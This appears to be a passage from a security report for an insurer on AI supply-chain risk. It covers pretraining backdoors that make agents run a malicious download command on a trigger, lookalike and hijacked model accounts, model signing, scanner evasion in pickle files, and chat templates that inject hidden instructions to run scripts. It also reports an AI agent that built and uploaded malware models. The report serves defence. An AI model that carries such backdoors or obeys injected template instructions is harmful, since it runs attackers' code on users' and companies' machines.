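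The file-path trigger worked even with paths that never appeared in the poisoned documents. After the first stage of post-training, the attack succeeded 92.0% of the time on new paths and 92.2% on familiar ones, so the model had learned the general pattern. Without the trigger, the poisoned agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of runs. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests.

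### Why a stated rule worked better than examples

All the results in the table come from documents that stated a rule in ordinary prose. One document, a note about a routine software change, mentioned that a certain path now called for the download command. The researchers also tried the more obvious method of writing sample conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. For the 4-billion-weight model, this achieved only 3.2% with the file path and 0.0% with the rare characters.

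Hu and colleagues suggest that the conversations taught the model a way of replying. Post-training also consists largely of conversations, so thousands of clean replies could overwrite that way of replying. The prose documents taught the model something more like a fact about the world. Clean post-training taught the model how to use commands but did not contradict that fact, so the model could act on it when it received a suitable request.

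The results at each stage of training fit this explanation. The backdoor had little visible effect right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format of an agent's conversations. After the first stage of post-training taught it that format, the success rate with the file path jumped to 92.0%, and later stages barely changed it. But the researchers did not test the explanation directly. Part of the gap may also come from the chat formats in the sample conversations, which differed from the finished agent's because an outside attacker would not know which format the supplier uses.

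Whatever the cause, the result is bad for suppliers because a false rule in a plausible technical note is much harder for a filter to recognise than a sample conversation containing commands. Many technical notes on the web also tell readers to download and run a script.

### The amount of poison

An attacker would struggle to supply 0.1% of a corpus. In Hu's experiment, that share was roughly 500,000 documents. At Graf's rate of inclusion, an attacker relying on comments would have to try to post on about 380 million pages to get that many into the corpus. Commercial corpora are many times larger than 100 billion tokens, so the same share would require even more documents.

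Hu and colleagues therefore tried smaller amounts of poison on the 4-billion-weight model, with the rare characters as the trigger and a single training run at each level. The finished agent produced the command for 0.8% of prompts at 0.01% poison, and for 1.4% at 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents. That is roughly 8 and 14 successes in about 1,000 test prompts, and the difference is probably chance, because more poison should not produce a weaker backdoor. The comparable run at 0.1% reached 20.0%, about twice the average of the three runs in the table, which suggests how much the results vary.

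The command never appeared on the same tasks without the trigger, so the 14 successes are probably a real effect of the poison. An attacker could still find this effect useful if thousands of people used the agent. But 2,500 documents achieved much less here than 250 did in Souly's experiment, where the model only had to learn to produce gibberish. The tests with smaller amounts of poison also did not include the more dangerous trigger, an ordinary file path. Nobody knows whether 2,500 documents would be enough for that trigger, which is what a buyer would most like to know.

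### Whether larger models are safer

Graf and colleagues also trained models on their comments, and their results seem to contradict Hu's. They taught models to favour one company over a rival, for example Boeing over Airbus, and then gave them clean post-training. Before post-training, poisoning 0.1% of the data raised the preference by nearly 20 percentage points at every model size. Afterwards, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. In Hu's experiment the larger models had the stronger backdoors, but the two experiments differed in almost every respect.

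| | Graf and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A general preference for one company | A fixed command after a trigger |
| Poisoned text | 40 short passages for each model, repeated | Varied documents on thousands of topics |
| Model sizes | 65 million to 1.3 billion weights | 0.6 to 4 billion weights |
| Pretraining text | More for larger models | 100 billion tokens for every model |
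| Post-training | Sample answers on chat and safety | Sample answers, preferences and command-line practice |
| Measure of success | Which of two answers the model rates as likelier | At least one malicious command in 32 runs |

The two results probably differ mainly because the behaviours differ. A larger model may learn more from the many balanced answers to everyday questions in clean chat data, which would weaken a preference between two manufacturers. A rule about one unusual file path is unlikely to come up in clean data, so post-training probably leaves it in place. If so, both results could be right, and larger models would be more likely to lose a general bias but also more likely to keep a specific rule. No experiment has tested this by training both behaviours into the same models.

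Hu's experiment, too, varied more than model size. All three models were trained on the same amount of text, so the smallest had about 167 tokens per weight and the largest only 25. This difference might explain some of the increase.

Neither trend can safely be extended to production models. Souly's 13-billion-weight models, the largest in any of these pretraining experiments, had no realistic post-training. Hu's models had full post-training but at most 4 billion weights, and the biggest commercial models are far larger than either. Many suppliers now also train on carefully chosen data between pretraining and post-training, and Hu and colleagues say the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. The insurer therefore has no grounds for choosing a larger or smaller model to avoid poisoning.

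### Poison that never contains the trigger

A supplier that searches its corpus for suspicious strings can miss a backdoor, even when it knows exactly what to look for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training text.

Each training document pushes a model's weights slightly in some direction, called the gradient. The researchers calculated the direction in which the secret prompt and response would push the weights. They then searched for other strings of tokens that would push them in nearly the same direction, by maximising the cosine of the angle between the two gradients (a cosine of 1 means the directions are identical). A model trained on enough of these strings moves towards the secret response, even though that response never appears in its training data.

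The method worked on models of 135 million to 1.4 billion weights with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. The researchers checked whether each token of the secret response was among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. An unpoisoned model would have less than a 1 in 10<sup>55</sup> chance of matching as many tokens as the largest model did, so that model had almost certainly learned the secrets. A token in the top 20 is often not the one the model writes, so this result is not an attack success rate.

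Bouaziz and colleagues intended the method for dataset owners who want to find out whether someone has trained on their data. To use it, an attacker would need the target's tokenizer and a similar model on which to prepare the strings. The researchers did not test whether the secrets survive post-training. The strings look like nonsense, and an ordinary quality filter rejected all of them, so for now a supplier that filters out low-quality text is fairly well protected. If someone made the method work with readable prose, neither a quality filter nor a search for the trigger would help much.

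### What has happened outside the laboratory

No production model is publicly known to have acquired a backdoor through poisoned pretraining data, but an unused backdoor could easily go unnoticed, and outsiders cannot inspect most suppliers' corpora.

A few researchers have looked for attacks. Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun serving different images, and found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 for a broader kind of attack, in which a hidden instruction stays inactive in many agents until a message triggers it and they destroy data. He found real incidents involving some of the steps but none involving the whole sequence. The hidden instruction could also sit in an agent's memory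 or software, so his finding is weak evidence about pretraining.

People are, however, trying to influence chatbots by publishing large amounts of text. The Pravda network, a group of automated news sites based in Moscow, published 3.6 million pro-Russian articles in 2024, according to PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein*. Hardly any people read them. Campaigners at the American Sunlight Project concluded that the articles were intended for machines and called the practice "LLM grooming". Leaked plans by a sanctioned Russian firm are more direct evidence of intent. They include reference websites designed for AI developers to collect as training data, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*.

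How well this works is in dispute. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots and reported that they repeated the network's false claims in more than 33% of cases. By contrast, when journalists at the German broadcaster NDR asked chatbots 30 questions, only two of the answers named the network as a source, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. The two figures do not strictly conflict, because a chatbot can repeat a claim without naming its source, and 30 questions is a small sample.

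The choice of questions also affects the result. If a tester asks about an invented scandal that only propaganda sites have covered, a search will find little else. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about the claims of a different Russian outlet, which is under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or strengthened the claims, while 52% directly refuted them. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate multiplies survey results, search trends and other estimates, so an error in any of them affects the total.

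None of these numbers establishes that the network has poisoned anyone's pretraining data. Seven of the ten chatbots NewsGuard tested cited specific Pravda articles, which strongly suggests that they found the articles by searching the web when the user asked. Demos likewise describes one of the methods it found as retrieval poisoning.

To measure an effect on pretraining, a tester would have to switch off web search and compare two versions of a model, one trained with the network's articles and one without. Only the supplier could do that for a commercial model. Centrum.cz also cites the 250-document result as proof of how little text is needed to get information into a model. The models in that experiment learned to produce gibberish after a trigger, so the result doesn't show how many articles it would take to make a chatbot repeat a false story as fact. If the network has affected pretraining,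 it has probably caused a general bias rather than a backdoor, similar to the preference for Boeing in Graf's experiment.

### Comparing suppliers

A buyer can't remove this risk by changing supplier, because many corpora draw on the same source. Common Crawl supplied 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM, two other widely used open corpora. A poisoned comment that gets into Common Crawl can therefore reach many developers. Suppliers differ more in how they filter the text, so the buyer should ask for details of their filtering.

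| What the supplier does | What this should catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Checks downloads against hashes from the time of collection | Content that someone replaced later | Content that was already bad |
| Removes comments, or filters them separately | Text posted on other people's pages | Pages that the attacker owns |
| Compares copies of a page from different dates | Suspicious new comments and edits | Poison present in the earliest copy |
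| Waits for corrections before using a copy of Wikipedia | Bad edits that volunteers soon reverse | Subtle edits that nobody notices |
| Rejects low-quality text | Gibberish and garbled strings | Well-written documents with a false rule |
| Rewrites web text before training | Gibberish and odd repeated instructions | About two-thirds of false claims |

None of the measures in the table would reliably stop Hu's prose documents. A supplier that takes all of them is still a better choice than one that cannot say what it does, because an attacker would have to write more carefully and more attempts would fail. The buyer should also ask whether the filters work in the languages it uses. Most of the non-English Wikipedias that Carlini and colleagues studied were easier to poison than the English one, and Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker needs less text to make up a large share of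 a small language's corpus.

Disclosure, like a bill of materials, is most useful after a warning. If researchers announce that someone has planted documents on a particular site, a supplier with good records can check whether its corpus includes them. When the corpus is public, as Dolma 3 is, customers and outside researchers can check for themselves. The insurer could also search a public corpus for its own name, its web addresses and the names of its internal systems, in case an attacker has chosen one of them as a trigger, but it could not search for a trigger it had not thought of. Publishing a corpus and its filters also lets attackers practise on them until their text gets through. For a buyer the benefit is probably still greater, because attackers can test even secret filters by trial and error, while nobody outside the supplier can search a secret corpus.

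Some risk remains after these comparisons, and every adapter or fine-tuned model built on the same base inherits it. The insurer's bill of materials already lists the base model's training data as undisclosed, and the insurer should add "poisoning not ruled out" to that entry. The broker needs the same note for its supplier's model. Tests for hidden triggers may reduce the uncertainty, but the acceptable level of risk depends mainly on what the model is allowed to do. A claims handler reads each letter the insurer's assistant drafts, so the insurer could reasonably accept a poorly documented model for that job but refuse it for an agent that runs commands on its servers.

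## Confirming who published a model and that it is unchanged

A company can choose its supplier carefully and still download somebody else's model. On Hugging Face, programs usually fetch a model using only its full name, which consists of the publisher's account name and the model's name. An attacker can register a plausible account name or take over one that its owner has given up.

### The fake Privacy Filter

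According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal details from text, in late April 2026. By 7 May, an imitation called Open-OSS/privacy-filter had reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the imitation, reports in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) that the attacker had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including a link to OpenAI's genuine documentation.

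The attacker changed only the instructions, telling users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. The function that fetched the malicious command was named as though it verified a checksum (a hash), so a developer skimming the code might have mistaken it for a safety check.

The repository gained about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attacker almost certainly inflated both numbers, so the download count is poor evidence of how many people ran the script. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names in one of two machine-made patterns, such as a first name, a surname and three digits. Some of the same accounts followed another user, who had uploaded six repositories with nearly identical malware on 24 April. Those repositories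 had names that borrowed from popular models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it.

The insurer removes customers' names from claims letters before it trains on them, so one of its engineers might well have searched for this kind of tool. Only the account name was wrong; the description would have looked right because OpenAI wrote it, and the popularity figures would have been reassuring.

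Huynh and Hardouin had demonstrated the same weakness in 2023 in *PoisonGPT*. They edited an open model, GPT-J-6B, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise answered normally. They uploaded it to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that made the original. The two models' accuracy differed by only 0.1% on a benchmark for toxic language, which would not be expected to detect a false claim about the moon landing. According to the AI Incident Database, the model's page carried a warning that it was not the real EleutherAI but did not mention the edit. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the researchers admitted what it was.

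### Account names that someone else can register

Even a correctly typed publisher name may lead to someone else's model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that when a publisher deletes its Hugging Face account, the name becomes available again. Anyone can then register it and upload a model under the old model name, and programs that still request the old model may download the new one.

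If the owner deleted the account, downloads fail until an attacker registers the name, so a company might notice. The attack is harder to notice if the owner transferred its models to another account before deleting the old one, as might happen when one firm buys another. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so downloads keep working. Once an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and users receive the attacker's model without any interruption.

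Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services that let customers deploy Hugging Face models without visiting Hugging Face. Google's Vertex AI listed several models whose publishers had deleted their accounts, each with a green tick to show that Google had verified it for deployment. The researchers registered one of the deleted account names and uploaded a model with code that connected back to their servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to the container running it, although the container had only limited reach within Google's cloud. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where it could have given an attacker initial access to a customer's Azure environment. The researchers removed the malicious code after each test.

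Google's tick meant that the model would run on Vertex AI, which is not one of the three things "verified" usually means. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers were gone, and it now blocks their deployment. The wider risk remained when Unit 42 published its findings, which included reusable names on Kaggle, Google's site for data scientists, and in thousands of open-source projects, sometimes in default settings or example notebooks.

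The insurer should therefore search its code for model names and look up each one on the hub. If a name redirects to a different account, the model may simply have a new owner, but the insurer should still switch to the new name before somebody registers the old one.

### How model signing works

A hub can reassign a name, so a company needs proof of origin that does not depend on one. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a group that works on the security of open-source software, published a standard format for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a method that suits models of any size and file type. It works as follows:

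1. The publisher computes a hash of every file in the model's folder. It can split very large files and hash the pieces in parallel.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest, so that one signature covers all the files.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and whatever users need to check them, such as a certificate, in a separate file that accompanies the model. If the publisher signs through Sigstore, an open-source signing service, a public log also records the event.
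5. The user checks the signature, recomputes the hashes of the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. Every file has to match.

The extra file is tiny. IBM's *granite-4.1-8b* takes up 17.6 GB on Hugging Face, and its signature file takes up 11.1 kB.

If a publisher instead signed each file separately, somebody could combine files from different releases and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows that with a single manifest, deleting one configuration file from a signed model makes verification fail, even though the weights are intact.

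Signing the whole folder, rather than only the weights, also protects the chat template. However, the verification tool lets users exclude files from the comparison, which leaves those files unprotected. IBM's *Signature verification* sensibly excludes only two items that the version-control system Git creates.

The insurer's engineers have edited their chat template, so the supplier's signature would fail on the folder the insurer runs. They should verify the original download, make the edit and then sign the result as the insurer's own release. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a new signature whenever anyone fine-tunes, quantizes or otherwise alters a model.

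### Key pairs, certificates and Sigstore

The format supports several ways of signing, which differ mainly in how the user learns who the signer is.

| | Plain key pair | Certificate | Sigstore identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signer must protect | A private key | A private key | The account it signs in with |
| What the user needs | The matching public key | The certificate of an authority it trusts | The expected account, and the sign-in service that vouches for it |
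| Who connects the signature to a name | The user, who has to know whose key it is | The authority that issued the certificate | The sign-in service, such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft |
| What a thief can do | Sign until users stop trusting the key | Sign until users reject the certificate | Sign while in control of the account, with each signature in the log |

A plain key pair works well within one company. The insurer's training system could sign each new adapter with the private key, and its servers could hold the public key. Between companies, the customer has to get the right public key, and an attacker who can replace the key on a download page can sign anything. A certificate reduces this problem because an authority has already checked the signer's name. The signer still has to guard a private key for months or years, and CoSAI warns that attackers can use a leaked key to sign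 malicious files.

With Sigstore, the signer logs in to an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that users can still verify the model after the certificate expires, because Sigstore's log proves the signing took place. A supplier who checks the log can also find any signature that a thief or rogue employee makes in its name, and Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch for unexpected uses of their identity. A customer who downloads a model signed this way before the supplier notices will still see a valid signature.

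OpenSSF recommends Sigstore but supports the older methods because many companies already have keys and certificates. A company that does not want a public record of its internal models can run a private copy of Sigstore.

### Why the insurer must name the signer it expects

Suppose an impostor copies the supplier's model page, uploads a model with a backdoor and signs it through Sigstore from an ordinary email account. The signature is valid and proves that the owner of that account signed those files. If the insurer's download script checks only that a valid signature exists, it will accept the impostor's model.

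The insurer therefore has to specify whose signature the verification tool should accept. The tool has no default, because no single signer would be right for every model. IBM, for example, tells users of its Granite models to specify the address granite.preview@ibm.com and IBM's own sign-in service. Users need both because the sign-in service confirms that the signer controls the address.

The check then gives these results:

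| What the insurer downloads | Valid signature | Expected signer | Files match | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier's release | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |
| The supplier's release with one file altered | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| An impostor's model with the supplier's signature file copied in | Yes | Yes | No | Rejected |
| An impostor's model that the impostor signed | Yes | No | Yes | Rejected |
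| A poisoned release that the supplier signed unknowingly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accepted |

The insurer should take the expected identity from the supplier's website or contract, not from the model's page on the hub. Whoever made the fake Privacy Filter page could easily have named their own address there as the official signer. The insurer should store the identity so that an engineer does not have to look it up again for each release.

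An impostor could also leave the model unsigned. Most models on public hubs have no signature, and a script that accepts unsigned models would let this one through without a signature check. The insurer needs to record which of its suppliers sign their models and reject any unsigned file presented as coming from one of those suppliers.

An attacker who controls the download could serve an old release that has a known flaw but still carries the supplier's valid signature. To catch this, the insurer has to compare the download's hashes with those of the version it meant to install.

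### Who signs models now

Hugging Face let publishers sign commits, the individual changes to a repository, but a few years ago almost none did. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21%. Outsiders also had trouble checking those signatures. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* reports that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own display of whether a signature was valid. The "verified" label beside a change on Hugging Face refers to the commit's signature and does not mean that the model has been checked.

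NVIDIA has gone furthest with the newer method. *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Customers can see a "Signed" badge on the model's page and verify the files with NVIDIA's public certificate. One of the company's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature proves that NVIDIA released that copy, but the customer still has to trust that NVIDIA started from Meta's genuine files.

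OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes an experiment in which publishers upload models with the normal tool and Kaggle signs them in the background, using the identity of the account. Publishers are more likely to adopt a method that takes no effort. However, an attacker who steals a publisher's Kaggle password could also get models signed, because Kaggle signs whatever the account uploads. A supplier can avoid this weakness by signing the model on its own systems straight after training, with a separate identity.

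Publishers on Hugging Face can add their own signature files, which users have to check themselves. IBM announced that it would sign all the Granite 4.0 models it publishes there, but in its instructions it still describes the feature as experimental and warns that updates may break it.

In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (July 2026), an interview, project leader Mihai Maruseac named NVIDIA and Kaggle as early adopters of model signing and said that model hubs, frameworks and other tools still had to adopt it more widely. He hopes that frameworks such as PyTorch will eventually verify a model before loading it, which would protect developers who never run a check. He also wants signing built into tools such as Ollama, which download a model automatically the first time a user's script needs it. For now, a company that wants to verify signatures usually has to add the step to its own systems.

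CoSAI divides signing into three levels of maturity. At the first level, a signature ties the model's files to the identity of its maker. At the second, signatures also link a model to the parts it came from, so the insurer could verify which base model and claims dataset its adapter came from. The third level adds signed statements about how the maker trained and tested the model, which the customer's systems check automatically. The insurer could then block any model without a signed test result.

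The current OpenSSF format covers the first level. Each signature file can hold only one kind of statement, so a model with a long history would need dozens of files. Maruseac's group is working on a second version that would combine them. One proposal puts each statement on its own line in a shared file, but someone could then delete an inconvenient line. Even at the third level, a signed test result is only the maker's claim. CoSAI advises customers to decide first whether they trust the signer, and to lower that trust if a claim turns out to be false.

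### Pinning, mirrors and approved publishers

The insurer can take three cheaper steps that do not require the supplier to sign anything.

The insurer can pin each model to an exact revision, so that its programs always request the same version of the repository. Unit 42 recommends this as a defense against attackers who register abandoned names. The revision identifier depends on the repository's contents, so an attacker who takes over a name cannot put different files behind the old identifier, and the download fails. The insurer has to pin the full identifier, because a label such as "main" always refers to the latest version.

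An internal mirror is a copy of the model on storage that the insurer controls. The insurer's programs download the model from there instead of from the hub, so they keep working if the publisher changes or deletes the original. Unit 42 advises companies to scan and verify a model before copying it, since any bad file would be copied too. The insurer also has to limit who can write to the mirror. If it signs each approved model and checks that signature when the model loads, an employee with access to the storage cannot swap the files unnoticed. For a model the size of IBM's 17.6 GB example, recomputing the hashes would take less than 20 seconds on a server that can read and hash 1 GB per second.

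Finally, the insurer can restrict downloads to a list of approved publishers. This would have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, because Open-OSS would not have been on the list. A written policy is unlikely to be enough, because some tools download models automatically. The insurer should therefore block its servers and developers' machines from connecting directly to model hubs and allow only the mirror to do so.

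| | Lookalike account | Reused account name | Stolen publisher account | Files altered on the hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved publishers | Stops it | Misses it if the list holds only names | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pinned revision | Misses it if the first choice was wrong | Stops it | Stops changes made after pinning | Stops it if the insurer also checks its own recorded hashes |
| Internal mirror | Misses it if someone copied the wrong model | Stops it for models already copied | Stops it for models already copied | Stops it for models already copied |
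| Signature from a named signer | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it unless the thief can also sign | Stops it |

Signing gives the broadest protection, but only for models whose makers sign. The other three steps work for every model and, combined, cover most of the same attacks. Their main gap is the first download of a new version, when the insurer has no earlier hash to compare and a thief may already control the publisher's account. Many staff accounts can carry this risk, since the 2023 study of Hugging Face found that any member with write permission could change all of an organisation's models. A signature is most valuable for that first download, so the insurer should ask for one when it negotiates with a supplier. If it cannot get one, it should get the hashes from the supplier through a separate channel.

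The broker cannot do any of this for its supplier's model, because it never receives the files. It can only make sure its requests go to the supplier's real servers, and ask the supplier whether it verifies the weights before loading them.

### A poisoned model with a genuine signature

These checks can't detect poison that was in a model before its honest maker signed it, although signing can expose some tampering inside the supplier. Maruseac mentions cases in which interns sabotaged other interns' training by altering a saved checkpoint, a copy of the weights from partway through a run. The supplier can detect such changes if it signs each checkpoint immediately after saving it and verifies the signature before resuming training.

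If someone later finds that a signed release was poisoned, the insurer has to search its mirror as well as its bill of materials, because a hub that takes down a model cannot delete the copies companies have already made.

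## Opening model and dataset files without running hidden code

A valid signature shows the insurer which supplier approved a model. The insurer still has to open the files to use them, and some file formats can run a program when opened. HiddenLayer reported that the fake Privacy Filter came with a separate script that users had to start themselves. Other hostile models run their code when an engineer loads them.

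Code or instructions can hide in several parts of a download:

| Hiding place | When it takes effect | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle file | When a program loads the weights | Everything that program has permission to use |
| Python files in the repository | When a user loads the model with remote code enabled | Everything that program has permission to use |
| Chat template | Whenever someone sends the model a message | The model's input, and sometimes the server as well |
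| Dataset loader or configuration | When a program opens the dataset | Files on that machine, and sometimes the whole machine |

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in way to save objects to a file, and PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, has long used it to save weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved objects. Most of these instructions are harmless, such as creating a table and filling it with numbers, but they can also fetch a Python function by name and call it, which programmers need for rebuilding complicated objects. An attacker can use this to start another program with the same permissions as the engineer or server that loaded the model. The file can also contain genuine weights, so the model may work normally afterwards.

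Some attackers upload malicious files that contain no model weights. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a repository from March 2026 that contained only a 10.2 KB pickle file. Loading it opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. The file had been on Hugging Face for three days and had 108 downloads. Every scanner on the site had either returned "No issue" or not yet examined it. Checking the file size would have exposed it, since a model with 1 billion weights usually takes up about 2 GB, nearly 200,000 times as much.

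### Why scanners passed the nullifAI models

Hugging Face checks uploaded pickle files with Picklescan, which compares the functions a file would call with a list of dangerous ones. In early 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two models that contained reverse shells but that Hugging Face had not labeled "unsafe". ReversingLabs called the evasion technique nullifAI.

PyTorch normally packs its pickle files in the ZIP format, but these files used 7z, which is probably why Picklescan did not flag them. PyTorch's ordinary loading function could not open them, so a victim would have had to unpack them another way. The pickle data also broke off with an error shortly after the malicious instructions.

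ReversingLabs tested the effect of such an error with its own harmless file, which created a short text document when loaded. Picklescan correctly warned about the file. The researchers then inserted a single byte just before the end, which made the file invalid. This time Picklescan reported an error but did not mention the dangerous function, because it checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions. Python also reported an error when it loaded the broken file, but it had already created the document, because it carries out each instruction as it reads it.

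A longer list of forbidden functions would not have fixed this. Researchers at another company, Checkmarx, had already shown a separate weakness in the list by finding functions that could run code but were missing from it. Python has thousands of functions, each installed library adds more, and an attacker needs only one dangerous function that the list's maintainers failed to anticipate.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in broken files. Screenshots of the repositories suggest that the models had gone unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). A screenshot described in heise online's *Hugging Face* shows that Protect AI's scanner and ClamAV, a free antivirus program, also found no problem.

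It is unclear whether anyone meant to use the models in an attack. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method because they did not imitate a popular model. But researchers usually make the demonstrations they upload harmless, and these models opened a working connection to a fixed address.

A safer approach is to list what a file may do and refuse everything else. PyTorch has done this by default since version 2.6. It accepts only the types of objects that model weights normally need, so it blocks even functions that nobody thought to forbid. Some older models fail to load under this rule, and an engineer in a hurry may turn it off.

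### Repository code and a model with no weights

Transformers, a library from Hugging Face, contains the code for most popular model designs. A publisher with a new design can put its own Python files in the model's repository and name them in a configuration file. Transformers runs those files only if the user turns on the *trust_remote_code* option. The publisher's code then runs before the program reads any weights.

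On 24 November 2026 the security company JFrog published a report on an AI agent that had built hostile models of this kind. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises the report. JFrog is highly confident that the agent was ARTEX, a system designed for attacking computers, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing it.

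The agent uploaded a model named llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which suggests a version of Meta's small Llama model, but the upload contained no real weights. The configuration file pointed to hostile Python files, and two pickle files contained the same code. The chat template was also written to break out of the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Transformers processes templates.

The code collected environment variables, settings where servers often keep passwords and keys. It also looked for an access token for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. It saved what it found as a new file in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. A company that lets its servers connect to Hugging Face might not notice the theft, because the stolen data goes to a site those servers already use.

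The code ran on the agent's own machine fourteen seconds after the upload, which JFrog believes was a test. The code sent the agent's API key and database password to Hugging Face, and JFrog used this data to work out what had built the model.

Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another model, mistral-7b-utterance. It had no weight files, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine, and Hugging Face displayed no warning. The site disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had run on a real victim's machine.

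Default settings would have stopped the attack in each form. Transformers leaves remote code off unless a user enables it, PyTorch 2.6 blocks the pickle files, and the Transformers sandbox blocks the template. But some model servers process templates without a sandbox and would have been exposed. ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. With the insurer's internal mirror, the servers no longer need to contact the hub at all.

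### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to store weights without pickle. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists each tensor (a table of numbers), its shape, the type of number it uses and its position in the file. The numbers follow the header. The format cannot encode a function call, so a well-made loader copies the numbers into memory without executing any code from the file.

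Safetensors protects only the file that holds the weights. The repository may still contain Python files, a tokenizer, configuration files and a chat template. JFrog's model with no weights would have worked just as well against a company that accepted only safetensors, if its engineers had enabled remote code. The format also doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights.

Many repositories offer the weights in both formats, and some loading programs fall back to pickle if they can't find a safetensors file. The insurer should set its programs to stop with an error instead.

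### Chat templates in GGUF files

Programs that run models on a personal computer, such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama, commonly use a format called GGUF. A GGUF file combines the weights, the tokenizer and usually the chat template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* notes that it can also contain system instructions, which set out how the model should behave.

A chat template normally marks which words came from the user and which from the assistant. Publishers write templates in Jinja, a small programming language with conditions and loops. A template can therefore add text that the user does not see to the model's input, either always or only when the user's message contains a certain phrase. Fogel described this danger in GGUF files in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025), and pointed out that companies check what users type and what the model answers but overlook the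 template, which operates between the two.

A sandbox is only a partial defence. It can stop a template from running commands on the server, the attack attempted in JFrog's example. It still allows a template to add a sentence to the model's input, because adding text is part of a template's normal function.

Sixteen months after Fogel's article, a researcher at the project malspark found hostile templates in use. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and examined 572,184 chat templates without running them. It found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had a total of 2,428 downloads by the next day.

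An account called Mir2k had published two of the five and advertised them as "uncensored". Someone had attached a Windows program to the end of each model file, after the weights. Software that runs GGUF models does not read that part of the file, so the models worked normally and the program did nothing by itself. In one file the program was compressed, which hid the patterns that antivirus software looks for.

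For the first few days, the templates were clean. On 26 November the account replaced them with versions that instructed the model to begin every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. If a user copied the command and ran it, it found the model file on the computer, extracted the hidden program and started it. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and take pictures with the webcam. When the computer was idle, the program used the processor to mine cryptocurrency.

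The other account, timdedid, had published three identical copies of a small model. Their files contained no hidden program, but if a user's message included the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download a script and run it without a visible window. An ordinary chatbot can't follow that instruction, but an agent with permission to run commands might, without the user having to copy anything. Malspark could not obtain the script, so its effect is unknown.

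Antivirus software and pickle scanners flagged none of the live files. The files contained no pickle data, so there was nothing for the pickle scanners to detect.

### When Hugging Face removed the five models

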